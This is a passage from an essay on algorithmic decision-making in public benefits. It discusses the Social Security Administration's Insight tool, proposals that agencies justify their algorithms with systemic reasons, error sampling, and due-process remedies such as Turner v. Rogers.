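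There is less evidence about hearings, where Insight was supposed to stop errors before they reached a claimant. The inspector general could not determine whether Insight had improved drafts or reduced remands, because the agency had not collected the figures. The agency replied that Insight could not guarantee fewer remands. Because the agency had introduced the software in stages, starting at five sites, it could have picked the first offices by lottery and compared them with the rest at almost no cost.

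Of the 274 users who answered the inspector general's survey, 80 percent found the flags accurate. But 71 commented that flags needed improvement or were wrong, and one had found legal errors in a decision that Insight passed. The agency's policy office had not reviewed the flags. Insight works mainly from the decision's text and the agency's case data, and according to the inspector general, it cannot search a claimant's file for a different date of onset. It can therefore help check whether a cited rule applies, but it might well pass a decision that misdescribes an X-ray.

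The Social Security Administration's (2024) inventory of AI systems lists Insight as still in use at hearings and appeals in January 2024. The agency's website now calls AI "super intelligence," and in *Super intelligence at Social Security* the agency promises a public inventory of how it uses AI. Glaze and colleagues noted in 2022 that formal evaluations of Insight's effect on accuracy and remands had been limited, and there appears to have been no rigorous evaluation since.

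### Making the agency justify the system

Sampling can show that a model wrongly refuses 8 percent of claimants, but not whether 8 percent is acceptable. *Algorithmic Reason-Giving, Arbitrary and Capricious Review* (2024) proposes that agencies disclose systemic reasons for the algorithms they use, and that courts set aside decisions based on an algorithm if the agency has not disclosed such reasons for it. How much an agency has to disclose would depend partly on the audience for the reasons and the kind of decision.

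This would apply something like the *State Farm* standard to the software's design. A benefits agency might have to explain why it chose a cutoff that wrongly refuses 3 percent of eligible people to keep wrongful payments below 5 percent, and how a more generous cutoff would have changed both figures.

Systemic reasons are also easier to check than individual ones. If the agency says that its cutoff wrongly refuses 3 percent and an independent sample finds 9 percent, its justification fails. Because the agency has to settle on the explanation when it chooses the cutoff, the duty to give systemic reasons is more likely to constrain it than a letter the software writes after each decision. But the agency holds the data, and a court that sees only the agency's own accuracy rate may end up in the same position as Congress with the Board.

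*Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* argues that federal courts should analyze data from agency appeals to identify recurring problems in disability rulings, instead of treating each appeal as an isolated dispute. A court can't learn the overall error rate from appeals, but it can find patterns, such as a hearing office that keeps ignoring the same kind of medical evidence.

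### What the wronged person gets

If the agency checks 2,830 of its ten million decisions, it will find about 226 errors. It can correct those, but roughly 799,774 people will still have a wrong decision, and the agency could publish an accurate estimate of its error rate every year without helping any of them.

Better accuracy also wouldn't answer every objection. *Managerial Courts*, by Engstrom, Marcus and Setzer, recounts that in 1982 U.S. Supreme Court Justice Lewis Powell warned that courts run like businesses could drift toward "wholesale justice." It also describes why courts took up such management anyway. When foreclosure filings in Miami's county court rose from about 9,500 to more than 121,000, its presiding civil judge concluded that the court could not "judge our way out" and hired case managers to screen the files. The same scholars favor such management, but they accept in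 *The New Due Process* that even excellent quality control can't give a person the dignity of being heard.

Individual reasons can also expose errors that a reviewer would miss. A reviewer compares a decision with the file, so they may not notice when the file itself is wrong. Anyone could have seen that Kémy Adé's refusal described the wrong job, because her actual work was described in her application. If the mistake had been in an employer's record, only she would have known, and only if the department had told her in the letter what it believed about her work.

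Ames and colleagues conclude that agencies need outside intervention and oversight as well as internal management. Marcus and colleagues likewise want courts to keep a hearing at the center and build quality control around it. Their model is *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), in which a South Carolina court jailed a father for a year over unpaid child support. Nobody had told him that the case depended on whether he could afford to pay. The U.S. Supreme Court did not require the state to give him a lawyer, but it found the procedure inadequate without substitutes, such as notice of the key question, a form to collect his financial details, a chance to respond, and an express finding that he was able to pay. These safeguards combine system design, such as the form, which helps everyone in his position, with a reason specific to him, the finding that he could pay.

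Sampling can also help individuals more if the agency acts on what it finds. Once reviewers discover the misread birth certificates, the agency can correct the fault, rerun all 10,000 files and write to everyone whose result changes. People who never appealed would then get their money. This works only for errors that follow a pattern, so people still need to be able to spot a one-off mistake in their file from the letter.

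One compromise is to give full reasons only on request. If the system refuses three million people a year and 2 percent of them ask, spending half an hour on each request would take about 15 full-time staff. But Mashaw's point about appeals also applies to requests, since the people who most need an explanation may be the least likely to ask for one. So every refusal should at least state the decisive fact and the rule, which the software can record when it decides, with a longer explanation available on request.

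Another option is to concentrate the effort where the stakes are high. A successful disability claimant receives around $270,000 over a lifetime, plus Medicare, according to Glaze and colleagues. It is reasonable to have a person work out and write the reasons for refusing such a claim, and to let software explain why a marketplace delisted a photo of a lamp. Cases in between are harder, such as Nick van Terheyden's blood test, which cost $350. An insurer would call that minor, but many patients would not. A fixed dollar limit would therefore work poorly unless anyone below it can still ask for a person to review the file.
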